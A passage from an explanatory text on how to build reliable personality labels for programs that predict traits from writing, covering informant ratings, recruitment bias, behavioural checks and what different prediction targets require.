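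At least two informants who have not read the texts would rate each writer separately. They should know the writer from different settings. If both of Maya's informants came from her quiet book club, they would probably agree that she is reserved, so one should come from her sales team. More informants are better. If any two informants' ratings correlate at .50, what they share accounts for 50 percent of the variance in one informant's ratings, 67 percent in the average of two and 75 percent in the average of three. Luan et al. (2019) describe a study in which one friend's ratings did not predict how long people lived, but the combined ratings of several friends did.

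Recruiting informants could distort the sample. Zola, Condon and Revelle, in *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, found that people who sought or provided informant reports were more open and agreeable than other participants. Researchers could reduce the problem by paying both participants and informants, and could measure it by keeping the questionnaires of participants whose informants never replied.

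The last source is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Short audio recordings could show how much people talk to others, university records could supply attendance and grades, and a game with real money could show how generous people are. Neuroticism is the hardest trait to check this way. Mood reports collected several times a day would help because they depend less on memory, but they are still self-reports.

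Such a dataset would also let researchers choose a label to suit their purpose:

| What the program should predict | Label | How to check the program |
|---|---|---|
| Self-image | The writer's own questionnaire scores | The same questionnaire on another day |
| Trait | Average of the self-report and at least two informant reports | Recorded behaviour and outcomes |
| Reputation | Average rating by several people who know the writer in the relevant setting | Ratings by other people from that setting |
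| Job performance | Work records, or ratings by several supervisors | Later performance |
| Impression on readers | Average rating by several people who have read only the text | Ratings by new readers |

To measure the trait, Maya's extraversion label would be the average of 60, 42 and 42, which is 48. A simple average suits extraversion because others can see it easily. For neuroticism, it would make sense to give the self-report more weight.

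An employer who wants to predict job performance has little reason to predict personality first. Suppose text scores correlate .40 with conscientiousness, and conscientiousness correlates .20 with performance. If the text scores are related to performance only through conscientiousness, they will correlate .40 × .20 = .08 with performance, which explains less than 1 percent of the variance in performance.
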